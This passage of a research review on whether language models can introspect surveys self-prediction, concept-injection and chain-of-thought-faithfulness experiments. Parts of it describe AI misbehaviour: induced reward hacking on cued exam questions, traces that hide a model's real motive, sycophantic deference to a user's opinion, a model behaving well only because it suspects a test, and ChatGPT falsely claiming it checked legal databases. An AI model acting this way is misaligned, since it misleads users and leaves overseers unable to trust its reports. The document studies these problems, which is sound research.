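For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 read the same transcripts and answered the same questions, with no training on the targets' behaviour. Each predictor's score was the chance that it would rate a random true claim as more likely than a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. The trained models scored within 0.03 of Opus on every set of claims. They still had room to improve, since Opus itself scored only 0.814 on claims about Gemma. So even after training on tens of thousands of examples, these models identified the causes of their own behaviour about as well as a capable outside model could from a single conversation.

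The training also helped the models judge the effect of planted hints, although it did not target them. In one test, a user gave an opinion about who was to blame in a personal story. In the other, the prompt hinted at the answer to an exam question. The models then had to say whether their answer would change without the opinion or hint. Each set had equal numbers of changed and unchanged cases, so the accuracy figures below can be calculated from the published true and false positive rates.

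| Target and type of hint | Target before training | Target after training | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 50.0% | 86.5% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam cue | 50.0% | 65.0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5 397B, user's opinion | 50.0% | 55.5% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3.5 397B, exam cue | 59.0% | 72.0% | 79.5% |

Qwen3-8B beat Opus at judging the effect of a user's opinion, but this isn't evidence of privileged access, because Opus hadn't trained on Qwen's behaviour. On the exam questions, Opus probably benefited from knowing the right answers. The cue sometimes pointed to the correct option, and a model that answers correctly would often have done so without it.

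### Asking why instead of whether

A yes-or-no question about an edit already contains a possible cause, so the researchers also trained the models to answer an open question about why they had behaved as they did, using the investigators' explanations as the correct answers. In the hint tests, Qwen3.5 397B improved from 59% to 68% at reporting when the hint was responsible for its answer, compared with 64% for Opus. Qwen3-8B did not improve. After training, it cited the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict, but also in 82% of the cases where it hadn't.

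The researchers then gave the explanations to other models and asked them to predict the effects of edits to ordinary prompts. The trained models' explanations helped weaker reader models but made stronger ones less accurate than they were with the transcript alone. The explanations confidently described the effects of particular edits and were often wrong. Mayne and colleagues had found that explanations usually help readers, but their models were mostly classifying cases from neat tables, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest this explains the difference.

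### The same training for another model

Karvonen and colleagues tested for privileged access using Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, each as both a target and an outside model. They trained both on the same 23,944 examples of Qwen's behaviour, with the same settings, and tested them on 1,497 new claims about Qwen. They then trained fresh copies of both on 23,944 examples of Llama's behaviour and tested these on 1,392 claims about Llama. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model predicted it. All four trained models came close to Opus or matched it.

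Tests of this size would very likely have revealed a large advantage. If each predictor is right about 75% of the time (roughly Opus's accuracy on claims about Gemma) and their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 percentage points. A self-advantage of 5 points would usually have been detectable, but one of 1 or 2 points could easily have been missed.

Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why their result differs from that of Li and colleagues, who found a self-advantage with the same two models in a hint setting. They suggest that such advantages are fragile, since Binder and colleagues found no sign of self-knowledge about hints. They also suggest that a predictor has to learn a target's general habits before it can use any private signal. That takes longer when the behaviours are so varied, and 24,000 examples may not have been enough.

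The difference may also come from the information the outside model was given. In Li and colleagues' test, the target's advantage seems to have come mostly from predicting its own answers. In the newer test, both predictors could read the target's response and were told how often the behaviour occurred, so the target no longer had that advantage. It would also have been hard for the target to simulate itself, because the responses could run to hundreds of words and the question described the edited prompt without showing it.

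Outdated labels could also explain the tie, because a model that correctly described its changed behaviour, as Guo and colleagues' models often did, would be marked wrong. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues trained another version of Qwen3-8B with a penalty that kept its ordinary behaviour almost unchanged. This version predicted no better than the earlier one, so outdated labels probably don't explain the tie.

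### How much weight the tie can bear

The tie is a little surprising even if neither model has privileged access, because similarity alone would normally give the target some advantage. Perhaps both predictors had mainly learned general rules about how prompts affect language models, for example that misleading names cause errors and unrelated code makes little difference. Such rules would work about equally well for Qwen and Llama, whichever model applied them. The test would then have been unlikely to detect anything specific to one model, private or not.

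The causes were also visible to a predictor reading the transcript, because every true claim concerns something that an editor can change in the prompt. In a comment on the forum post *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, one of the paper's authors says that this makes it possible, by construction, to do well without looking inside the model. The author was discussing tools that read activations, but the same applies to models that might read their own.

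Still, a predictor can identify a possible cause without being able to tell whether it affected the behaviour. In one case, a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the goals of the channel "xqc", which is the name of a famous streamer but was also the default setting of an unrelated tool described in the prompt. Changing the default eliminated the behaviour, so Gemma had been copying it. Opus, reading only the transcript, gave the correct answer a probability of 56%. A model with access to what had produced its choice would have identified the right explanation. The tie is therefore evidence that Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B cannot tell which of several visible cues caused their behaviour, at least after this amount of training.

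CHIVE is much less informative about causes that don't appear in the text. The same forum comment gives the example of a model that refrains from causing harm because it recognises that it is being tested, but doesn't say so. Researchers could try to make the scenario more realistic and see whether the model behaves worse, but it is hard to build a convincing scenario in which a model could do serious harm. Privileged access would be most valuable in cases like this, which CHIVE is least suited to testing.

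Size also matters, since only the largest of the Qwen3 models that Atkinson and colleagues tested learned to report its instilled preferences. A tie between two models of 8 billion weights is therefore weak evidence about models many times larger. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 397B on its own behaviour, but they didn't train another large model on the same examples, so their results can't show whether two models of that size would also tie.

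The yes-or-no format also discards information. A model might have a faint sense that one cue mattered more than another, but this would rarely change its answer about a 30-point threshold.

Another of the paper's experiments makes it less likely that the targets' activations contained a strong signal connecting the cue to the behaviour. The researchers gave Opus three tools that read a target's activations. Two describe the activations in words, and the third breaks them down into labelled features. None of the tools improved Opus's predictions about Gemma or Qwen3-8B. For Gemma, Opus scored between 0.808 and 0.812 with the tools and 0.814 from the transcript alone. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the cue and the behaviour, but seldom any connection between them. One tool's output included an explicit statement that the cue caused the behaviour for only 3 of 479 true claims. A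 model might be able to use information in its activations that these tools miss, but if the connection were easy to read there, the tools should have helped at least a little.

### What a stronger test would change

The next comparison could begin with Qwen3.5 397B, since a version trained on its own behaviour already exists. Researchers would need to train a second model of similar ability on the same 40,368 questions. They could also apply each edit to both models and keep only the edits that change just one model's behaviour. A general rule would give the same prediction for both models and so be right only half the time, which would make any knowledge of a particular model easier to detect.

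Claims with less obvious causes would be worth including. Before the main tests, Karvonen and colleagues removed claims whose causes were vague, along with edits that changed several things at once or whose effects they couldn't reproduce. When they put all of these back, the self-trained models slightly outperformed Opus, by 0.015 for Qwen3-8B and 0.033 for Qwen3.5 397B, and most of the gain came from the vague cases. The models may have had private knowledge of these causes or just learned from their training examples. The privileged-access test left these claims out, so there is no cross-trained model for comparison.

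Asking for an estimate of the new rate, or for a ranking of possible causes, would reveal smaller differences than a yes-or-no question would. If a self-advantage then appeared, the researchers would still have to check whether a near-copy of the target model could match it. To test for knowledge that no reader of the transcript could have, they would have to put the cause outside the prompt, for example by changing the model's activations directly.

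## Detecting states planted inside the model

When researchers plant a state directly in a model's activations, nobody can discover it by reading the conversation. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first published in October 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic planted states in nine Claude models and asked whether they noticed anything. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, which now have several successors, did best. They noticed the planted state and named it correctly about 20% of the time.

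### Concept injection

To find a pattern of activations for "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it answered the request "Tell me about bread". He then subtracted its average activations for the same request about other words. In a different conversation, he added the resulting pattern to the activations at one layer:

new activations = old activations + α × pattern for "bread",

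where α sets the strength. This is the same operation as steering, but Lindsey calls it concept injection because he used it to ask models about the added pattern itself.

In the main experiment, researchers told the model that they could inject "thoughts" into it, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. To count as a success, an answer had to be coherent, report an injected thought and name the right concept. It also had to report the thought before mentioning the concept, because otherwise the model could have inferred the injection from its own words. In one response that failed this last requirement, the model denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" for no apparent reason, and then changed its answer.

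The 20% success rate is for the most effective injection strength and layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. Models often missed weak injections, and strong injections took over the whole response. In one case, the model denied that there was an injected thought but added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed," when the injected concept was the ocean. In 100 trials without an injection, the released Claude models never reported one, which is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

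Success also depended on telling the model about injections. When Lindsey just asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injecting a concept raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers showed any sign of the injected concept.

### Evidence about causes

Lindsey sets four criteria for introspective awareness:

- The model's description of its state must be accurate.
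- The description must depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description.
- That influence must be internal, and not pass through text the model has already written.
- The model must register that it is in the state, and not merely put the state into words.

To explain the fourth criterion, Lindsey imagines researchers stimulating a model so that it tends to say "love". If asked what it is thinking about, the model might begin "I am thinking about" and then say "love" because that is now the most likely word. It would be right without having recognised anything about itself. Asking whether there is an injected thought makes this less likely, because the pattern for "love" shouldn't by itself produce a "yes". Lindsey checked that injections didn't make Opus 4.1 say "yes" to unrelated questions. He also told the model it could talk about any concept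 it liked if it detected nothing, so it could mention the injected concept without claiming to detect it. It still succeeded in 18% of trials. He regards these results as only indirect evidence for the criterion.

Lindsey's experiment provides much better evidence for the second criterion than the self-prediction experiments do. Nobody could trace those predictions to a particular state, and similarity might explain the models' advantage. Lindsey changed only the activations, and the model's answer changed. Similarity can't explain this result, because an exact copy that read the same text with unaltered activations would be in the same position as the model in the trials without an injection, where it never reported a thought.

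### Noticing something without knowing what

Naming an injected concept is less impressive than noticing that one was injected, because the injection itself makes a model more likely to mention the concept. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) examined the two abilities separately by injecting 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B at many layers and strengths. The percentages in the first two rows are for coherent answers at the best layer for each measure.

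| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported an injected thought | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Named the right concept | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| "Apple" as a share of wrong names | 74.8% | 21.3% |

When the models guessed wrong, they tended to name common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever concept the researchers had injected. If the models had partly recognised the concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it, such as "flour" for "bread".

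Other experiments also separated noticing an injection from naming the injected concept. When Lederman and Mahowald made Qwen say the concept word before they asked about injections, it named the concept correctly up to 17.7 percentage points more often and detected the injection up to 11.4 points more often. When they stopped the injection before Qwen began its answer, it still reported a thought about as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less often if the injection was in a later layer. With injections at layer 35, Qwen's wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into an answer, and its correct ones about 43 words in.

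Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual, and the continuing injection then sometimes pushes them towards the right word. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view that people may notice that something has happened in their minds and then invent an account of it.

This is good evidence about how the two models usually arrive at a name, though it doesn't show that detection never carries information about the concept. Opus 4.1 detected and named abstract nouns such as "justice" better than other kinds of word. Lederman and Mahowald also discuss an experiment by Theia Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, in which the model's stored activations still distinguished the injected concept from others after the injection stopped. They reply that a trace can persist without the model recognising it.

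Even the detection rates probably overstate what the models notice. When Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen whether *another* model had received an injected thought, at many layers it said "yes" as often as it did about itself. At layer 30, it said "yes" more often about itself, but a strong injection also led it to claim that it felt as though it had hands in 29% of answers. In 16.3% of coherent answers, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Lindsey's control questions had nothing to do with injections or strange experiences, so they might have missed a similar bias toward saying "yes" in Claude.

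### Odd activations and odd prompts

A model that detects something unusual may not be detecting a change to its activations. In Lindsey's main experiment, the model's state was unusual exactly when he had injected something, so a model that responded to anything odd would have scored just as well. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which they made the prompt odd without injecting anything into the activations. In their "gaslight" condition, the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, such as sushi, and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. They did this with 32 concepts, 500 times each.

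The researchers first let the models choose only between "injection" and "no injection". Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B performed roughly as Claude had, correctly detecting a fair number of injections with very few false alarms in ordinary trials. But both also frequently reported an injection in the gaslight trials. The researchers then added a third option, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama scored near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly said that nothing had happened. The models failed this harder test with every prompt wording that had reproduced Lindsey's result.

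These results undermine the claim that the models recognise injections as injections, but they don't weaken the case for privileged access, because the text in the injection trials was ordinary and anything unusual had to be in the activations. Singh and colleagues accept this. They also accept that a system could monitor its own states without knowing where they came from, much as a person can have a tune in her head without knowing whether she has just overheard it.

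Singh and colleagues' main objection is that privileged access is necessary for introspection but not sufficient. Suppose a simple rule makes a model write "my activations were altered" whenever its activations exceed a certain size. The report could be accurate, and it would depend on an internal state that no reader can see. But the model could follow this rule without representing the state *as* its own. Singh and colleagues wouldn't consider passing their three-option test enough to show introspection, and would be more convinced by a signal that responded to many kinds of abnormality, that the model used for other purposes (such as deciding how cautiously to answer), and that researchers could separate from simpler cues such as size.

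If a simple rule made an assistant tell a customer "I chose these headphones because they came first" only when that was true, the explanation would be useful to the customer and would rest on privileged access, whether or not it counted as introspection.

### Having information and reporting it

A model can also carry information about an injection without being able to report it. In November 2026, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, had OLMo 3 32B read nine numbered sentences while they altered its activations on one of them. The model had to say which sentence they had altered, so a tendency to say "yes" couldn't help it. On the same trials, they trained a probe to identify the altered sentence from the model's activations just before it answered.

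| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Even before training, when the network's weights were random, the probe found the right sentence 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. Early in training, the location was easy to read from the activations, but the model couldn't report it at all. So finding the cause of a choice in a model's activations doesn't show that the model can report it.

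The finished model's high score also calls for some caution. The added pattern was four times as large as a typical activation, and a simple probe could find its trace almost every time. The causes of an ordinary choice may leave much fainter traces. When Rubin and colleagues made a change of the same relative strength at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the model's accuracy fell to 37.7%. Song and colleagues' stricter definition also requires that an outsider couldn't do as well with the same amount of computation or less. The probe might do so, which would make the model's report redundant.

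### States the model produces itself

Models don't encounter injections in ordinary use, so it matters whether they also have access to states they produce themselves. In September 2026, Aoki and colleagues tested whether models could control such states. Their definition of privileged access has two parts, and the first requires that nobody can recover the state from the text alone. Li Ji-An and colleagues had not met this requirement in an earlier study. They showed models example sentences, labelled by a probe that classed the model's activations as morally good or bad, and then asked for a new sentence that matched one of the labels. Anyone could infer from the examples what the labels meant, so the models could succeed just by writing an obviously kind sentence.

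To prevent this, Aoki and colleagues told models to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and gave them a score after each turn without saying what it measured. In one condition, the score was higher when a probe rated the activations as more positive in sentiment, and in another, when it rated them as more negative. A model that could find and adjust the relevant state should have shifted its activations in opposite directions in the two conditions. In the middle layer, however, the activations of all four models became more positive in both conditions, and even when the scores were random.

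Of 120 combinations of model, topic, layer and measure, 45 showed a significant difference in the expected direction, but every effect was small. The scores might account for some of these differences, if reading a series of high numbers makes a model's activations more positive. The experiment is also weak evidence about self-reports, because a model might be able to report a state that it can't control.

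In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (October 2026), Tang, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned small models to report low-level signals, such as the activation of a single neuron while Llama 3.2 1B read a particular word. After ordinary fine-tuning, the reports closely matched the real values. But when the researchers replaced a value while the model was running, the reports often didn't reflect the new one. For neurons in late layers, reports of the replaced values were no better than chance at any word but the last. The model had apparently learned to estimate the neuron's activation from other information that usually accompanied it, which is the causal bypassing that Morris and Plunkett had warned about.

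The remedy was to replace some values during training as well and require the model to report the replacements. Training then minimised

*w* × (error on natural values) + (1 − *w*) × (error on replaced values) + β × (drift from the original model),

where *w* and β set the importance of each part. The new reports followed replaced values much better, especially for neurons in the middle layers, and were still accurate about natural ones. The improvement was greatest on text unlike the training text, such as Bengali, which suggests that reports based on the right signal are more reliable in unfamiliar conditions. But the skill didn't transfer to neurons or layers that the model hadn't trained on.

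Tang and colleagues argue that a faithful report must reflect a state's value both when it arises naturally and when researchers have replaced it. A model is bypassing the state if it reports only natural values, and detecting an anomaly if it reports only replaced ones. Lindsey's main experiment tested only planted states, so it couldn't show whether Claude would notice a concept that arose naturally.

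### From a planted concept to a planted motive

None of these states was a motive. The injected concept "bread" is temporary, and a model can have it in its activations without choosing anything because of it. Lindsey suggests extending the method to preferences and behavioural tendencies.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing how a model explains its motives. He showed Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but forced it to reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say this, it usually said the reply was an accident. If he had injected the pattern for "bread" while the model read the sentence, it was more likely to claim that it had meant to say "bread", and it made up a reason. Injecting the pattern after the reply had no such effect. The model's account of its intention therefore relied on privileged access to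 its earlier activations, but it was still wrong about what caused the reply, because Lindsey had chosen the word.

To plant a motive, researchers could find four steering vectors that make a shopping assistant favour low price, long battery life, popularity or first place in the list. They could then offer it headphones A and B, where A is better on all four counts. With any one of the vectors active, the assistant should answer "A". To confirm that the battery vector has planted the intended motive, the researchers would swap the two battery lives and check that the assistant now answers "B", then check that swapping the prices, popularity or order doesn't change the answer. The vector would have to be strong enough for battery life to outweigh everything else.

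Next, the researchers would ask the assistant which of the four considerations had decided its choice. The listings and the answer "A" are the same in every case, so if they used each vector equally often, an unaltered copy reading the conversation could do no better than 25% on average. In 200 trials, a guesser would usually score between 19% and 31%. A score well above 31% would be evidence that the assistant's report depended on the planted state.

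The researchers would have to switch off the vector before asking, because it might otherwise make the assistant talk about batteries whatever the question. The model could still draw on its earlier activations. They should also ask why another assistant had chosen A. If the model gives the same answer about itself and the other assistant, it may just be primed to mention batteries. Some questions should leave out any mention of planted motives, since no customer would know to mention them. The earlier experiments on steering and risk lacked most of these features, and they asked models about their general attitude to risk rather than what had decided a particular choice.

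The same assistant would also have to identify motives it had acquired in ordinary training. Researchers could find these motives by swapping features between the listings, without any steering. If the assistant couldn't identify them, it might only be detecting a trace that injection leaves, and a customer would learn nothing about a preference for first-listed products that it had always had.

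## Whether access to motives shows up in written reasoning

A customer can sometimes read an assistant's reasoning trace, though not its activations. If a model examines its motives before it acts, the trace is a natural place to do it. Under Korsgaard's awareness condition, an agent can assess a motive only if she is aware of it. Whether a trace could meet that condition depends on how the agent must know the motive, and philosophers disagree about this.

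### Whether awareness needs privileged access

Peter Carruthers argues in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011) that people find out what they have judged and decided by interpreting their own behaviour, circumstances and inner speech, using the same faculty with which they interpret other people. In his view, they have more evidence about themselves than anyone else has because only they hear their inner speech. If he is right, and if people are ever aware of their motives in Korsgaard's sense, then inference must be enough for that awareness. A shopping assistant could also become aware of its motives by inference. Given a log of its past recommendations, it could notice that it nearly always picks the first-listed product, consider whether that is a good reason to recommend these headphones, and compare the two pairs again in the opposite order.

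Richard Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) explains why inference might not be enough. It describes a patient in psychoanalysis who becomes convinced, partly by her analyst, that she feels betrayed by someone. But when she considers whether that person did betray her, she finds no good reason to think so. She knows about her attitude as she might know about a stranger's, and her own view of the facts doesn't change it. Moran thinks people ordinarily know their beliefs and intentions by making up their minds. If a friend asks a woman whether she believes it will rain, she considers the evidence about rain, and her conclusion is her belief. Similarly, if she decides that battery life is the best reason to buy some headphones, that decision normally makes it her reason.

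The experiments have looked for a different kind of privileged access, the ability to detect a state that already exists. Moran's agent instead commits herself to a reason. A model could detect its preference for first-listed products perfectly through its activations and still be in the patient's position if thinking about the merits of the headphones did not weaken the preference.

Alex Byrne's account falls between these two. In *Transparency and Self-Knowledge* (2018), he proposes that people follow the rule "If *p*, believe that you believe that *p*." A woman who concludes that it will rain can infer that she believes it will rain. The inference needs no evidence about her behaviour, and it works only for her own beliefs, since rain is poor evidence about what her neighbour believes. So Byrne can explain how a person has privileged access without looking inward. But, as with GPT-5.2's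 driving dilemmas, the rule won't reveal a motive that the agent doesn't regard as a reason.

The philosophy preprint *Missing the Subject* argues that current language models do not introspect at all, because they lack a subject who persists while the introspection takes place. Even if a subject exists for the length of a conversation, it argues, a model's self-reports rest on public text that would support the same judgment about another system, so the model could be wrong about *whose* state it is reporting. The preprint also argues that monitoring one's own states and using the results to control behaviour is not enough for introspection, because many systems that plainly don't introspect do this.

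Lederman and Mahowald's experiments bear on the objection about whose state a model reports. When they asked Qwen3-235B about injected thoughts in another model, at many layers it reported them as often as it did in itself. The preprint predicts this kind of mistake. But the injections left no trace in the text, so Qwen wasn't relying on public text alone.

| View | What counts as success | What a reasoning trace would have to show |
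|---|---|---|
| Carruthers | A correct interpretation of oneself, from any evidence | It names the real motive |
| Byrne | A correct conclusion about oneself, reached by considering the world | The considerations it discusses are the ones that decide the choice |
| Moran | A reason that the agent adopts by deliberating | The choice would change if the deliberation came out differently |
| *Missing the Subject* | A persisting subject's report of a state that it could not mistake for another's | No trace would be enough, just as a fictional diary doesn't show that its character exists |

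Korsgaard wants the agent to be aware of an impulse so that it no longer determines what she does. For this, the agent has to identify the impulse correctly before she acts, and her verdict on it has to affect what she does. The assistant with the log can identify its motive before it acts, so Korsgaard's condition doesn't seem to require privileged access.

Access would still help in particular cases, because the log shows only a tendency, and this time the assistant might be about to recommend the headphones for their battery life. But it could check this as an outsider would, by comparing the pairs in both orders. More information about herself wouldn't solve the problem Moran's patient has, because her verdict makes no difference to what she feels. Experimenters don't need to settle how a model knows about a motive before testing whether its verdict on that motive changes its choice.

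### Confabulation and thinking step by step

Even if inference is enough for awareness, it has to be accurate, and Hilary Kornblith doubts that it usually is. Nagel (2024), in *Reflection, confabulation, and reasoning*, describes Kornblith's view that people who ask themselves why they hold a belief often come up with reasons they never had. Nagel finds an extreme case of this in ChatGPT. In 2023, the lawyer Steven Schwartz asked it whether *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, a case it had supplied for his brief, was real. ChatGPT replied that it had double-checked and that the case was in the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. The case was fictitious, and ChatGPT had no access to either database.

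Nagel concludes that ChatGPT "cannot introspect". It continued the conversation in the most probable way, and once a claim is part of the text, the probable continuation is a defense of it. She objects that ChatGPT's story had no connection with what had produced the earlier statement, so an account that did depend on those causes would presumably count as a success. The case is a good reason to distrust what the ChatGPT of 2023 said about its sources, but it is weak evidence that language models in general have no access to their states. Lindsey's injection experiments with later models are evidence against that broader claim.

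Nagel thinks models do better at something close to reflection. The prompt "Let's think step by step" raised the score of Google's PaLM on children's arithmetic problems from 12.5% to 43.0%. PaLM could already do the individual sums, and writing out the steps let it use each result in the next step. Nagel calls this reflection in a loose sense, because the model turns to other beliefs that bear on the question. But these beliefs are premises rather than motives. A model comparing two pairs of headphones could state both battery lives correctly in its written reasoning even if the order of the listings decided its recommendation.

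### Two tests for a reasoning trace

A model that reads its own reasoning trace has the same text as any other reader, so reading the trace can't give it privileged access to its motives. If the model has such access, that access can show only in what the model writes.

One way to test a model's written reasoning is to change the input and check whether the stated cause affects the answer. Suppose a model recommends one of two products and writes that it chose on battery life. Swapping the two products' battery lives should then change the recommendation, and swapping the order in which they are listed should not. Reasoning that passes this test is accurate, but it doesn't show privileged access, because an outsider might have guessed the same cause.

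The other test is whether the trace contains information that an outside model couldn't have supplied. The outside model would see the prompt and the target's answer, train on the same examples of the target's behaviour, and write its own account of how the target reached the answer. Experimenters would then compare how well readers predict the target's other choices from each account. Mayne and colleagues ran a similar test on explanations rather than traces, and most of the benefit remained when an outsider's explanation replaced the model's own. *Strangers to Themselves* suggests that the test is hard to pass, because across its nine evaluations other models' self-descriptions predicted a target's behaviour at least as well as the target's own self-description did.

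A trace can also influence the answer, as the explanations in Mayne and colleagues' study could when they came before it. If a model writes "the professor thinks it's A, so I'll choose A", it will probably choose A, even if nothing in the model favoured A until it wrote the sentence. The trace is then accurate because it created the motive it describes. Moran might welcome this, since the model's written deliberation settled what it did. But the trace's accuracy isn't evidence that the model had access to an existing motive. Experimenters could test whether the sentence influenced the choice by deleting it, letting the model continue from that point, and seeing whether it still chooses A.

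### Teaching a model to admit that it exploits a scoring flaw

During reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and becomes more likely to give the kind that earn a high score. If the scoring has a flaw, the model may learn to exploit it, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) deliberately induced this behavior in Llama 3.1 8B to find out whether the model's written reasoning would disclose it.

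The researchers added cues to exam questions from MMLU, each pointing to a wrong answer. One cue said that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another was code that accepted only that answer. During reinforcement learning, 90% of the questions had a cue, and the model earned its reward by giving the cued wrong answer on these and the correct answer on the rest.

Before this stage, the researchers put one version of the model through what they call verbalization fine-tuning. They found questions where a cue had changed Llama's answer but the trace didn't mention the cue. They then took the reasoning Llama had written for the same questions without the cue, had Claude Sonnet 4 edit it to acknowledge the cue and end with the wrong answer, and trained Llama on the edited traces. These traces covered only two of the seven cues, a black square beside an option and a wrong first answer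 that the researchers had forced on the model. They trained a comparison version to ignore those two cues. The table shows averages for the other five.

| Training before reinforcement learning | Influenced answers that admitted the cue, before | The same, after | All answers that followed a cue without admitting it, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 88% |
| Learning to ignore cues | 4% | 1% | 99% |
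| Learning to admit cues | 43% | 94% | 6% |

The last column shows the share of answers that a cue influenced, multiplied by the share of those answers that didn't mention the influence. After reinforcement learning, cues determined at least 99% of the answers in all three versions, so all three had acquired the same motive, but they differed in whether they wrote it down.

The model also admitted to following cues that were absent from both kinds of training. When Turpin and colleagues left three cues out of the reinforcement learning as well, the model still came to follow them in 72% of cases, and it admitted this in its traces in 74% of those cases.

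The traces' 94% accuracy overstates how well the model could identify what influenced it. Once cues decide every answer, a model can be right every time by always reporting that the cue influenced it. The researchers also measured balanced accuracy, which averages how often the trace reports a real influence and how often it reports none when the cue had no effect. Guessing scores 50%. On cues it hadn't learned to report, the model scored 68% before reinforcement learning and at most 77% during it, when it could distinguish the two cases fairly well. Its score then fell to 57% as it began to report the cue's influence almost every time.

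An outside observer could probably do better by assuming that a cue influenced the answer whenever the two match, since an influenced answer always matches its cue. After learning to admit cues, Llama still answered 70% of ordinary questions correctly. If its mistakes fell evenly on the three wrong options, it would match a cue by coincidence about 10% of the time. The observer would then catch every influenced answer and wrongly flag about 10% of the rest, for a balanced accuracy of about 95%. However, the observer would have to know which part of the prompt was the cue. An admission in the trace is useful to a reader who would have missed it.

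The way the researchers made the training examples is another reason to doubt that the traces show privileged access. An outside model wrote the admissions, and its only evidence that the cue had changed the answer came from the experimenters, who had run the question with and without the cue. The edited reasoning had never led Llama to the answer it was supposed to explain. Llama may have learned to use whatever access it has, or it may have learned to mention conspicuous cues and then do what they suggest.

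One side effect was that, on some questions, the model wrote that it was biased towards an option because it had considered that option early, though it hadn't been trained to mention the order of the options. Turpin and colleagues don't know whether it was inventing a bias or reporting a real one. They could test this by reordering the options and checking whether these admissions appear mainly on questions where the answer changes. If they do, the model would be describing a motive it had not been trained to report.

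### Planted cues and ordinary questions

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded traces for helping a reader predict what the model would do in another situation. Their main model was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They ran it on a question with a cue and again without one. A second model, the simulator, read the first question, the trace and the answer, and predicted the answer without the cue. If it was wrong, gpt-oss-120b rewrote its own trace to say that the cue had influenced it, up to ten times, until the simulator predicted correctly. Leaving out a small constant, training then minimised

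−*R* × log *p*(helpful trace and its answer) − 0.4 × *R* × log(1 − *p*(misleading trace and its answer)),

where *R* gives more or less weight to an example according to how the trace affected the simulator's prediction. Nothing in this formula discourages the model from following cues. It can defer to the professor as often as before, provided the trace reveals it.

The researchers limited every question to two options. This makes the answer alone less informative than in the experiment with Llama, because an answer that matches the cue will often have been the model's choice anyway. They scored the predictions by

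√(share of influenced answers that the simulator recognised × share of uninfluenced answers that it recognised),

which is zero for a simulator that always blames the cue and for one that never does. Across four sets of questions, training raised this score by 31 to 48 points. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator recognised 12% of the influenced answers before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%. A simulator that saw the answer but not the trace hardly improved, so the new information was in the traces.

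In one example, a woman has eaten a doughnut that her husband was saving, and the user says she did nothing wrong. Before training, gpt-oss-120b noted the user's opinion in its trace and gave the same answer, but didn't say that the opinion had influenced it. After training, it wrote that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate and that it would normally say so, then added, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." The motive appears in the trace before the model answers, which is enough to meet the awareness condition on the inference view. But the model follows the motive without considering whether the user's opinion is a good reason to change its verdict.

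The results were much weaker when the second question was a variation on the first instead of the same question without a cue. Another model wrote the variations, for example by asking about a mixture of gases instead of minerals, or about the least instead of the most. Hase and Potts kept those where the model and the simulator disagreed about the correct answer, so that the simulator would need the trace. Training improved the simulator's predictions by about 2 points. On two of the four sets of questions, reading the trace improved predictions by only 1.5 points before training, and by 2.4 and 3 points afterwards. On the other two, predictions improved because the model's answers had become easier to predict, even without the trace.

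The skill did not transfer between cues and general questions in either direction. It also barely extended to cues against an answer, such as a comment in the prompt that marks an option as incorrect. Qwen3-235B's score rose from 34% to 72% for cues that favour an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues that oppose one. Yet opposing cues changed 18% of answers, nearly as many as the 22% changed by favouring cues.

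If a model could generally tell what had influenced it, it should be able to report both kinds of cue. The pattern looks more like a learned habit of acknowledging one familiar kind of influence. However, Hase and Potts point out that language models often have trouble with negation, which might explain the result for opposing cues.

The researchers didn't set out to test for privileged access. Comparing their simulator with and without the trace shows how much the trace helped it, but the simulator hadn't been trained on the model's behaviour, and no outside model wrote a competing trace. The traces about cues became accurate and useful, but we don't know whether an outside model with the same training could have written equally good ones. The traces may also have influenced the answers they explained.

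### Traces that credit the wrong cause

*Would this change your answer?* traced causes that occurred in ordinary conversations and had not been planted by anyone. An appendix gives results from running the same pipeline on Qwen3-8B with reasoning on. In one case, a user had asked for a short story about two shows from a list of 14. Qwen chose the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and the reasoning trace described it as a good choice because it had been a big hit. The show was first in the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

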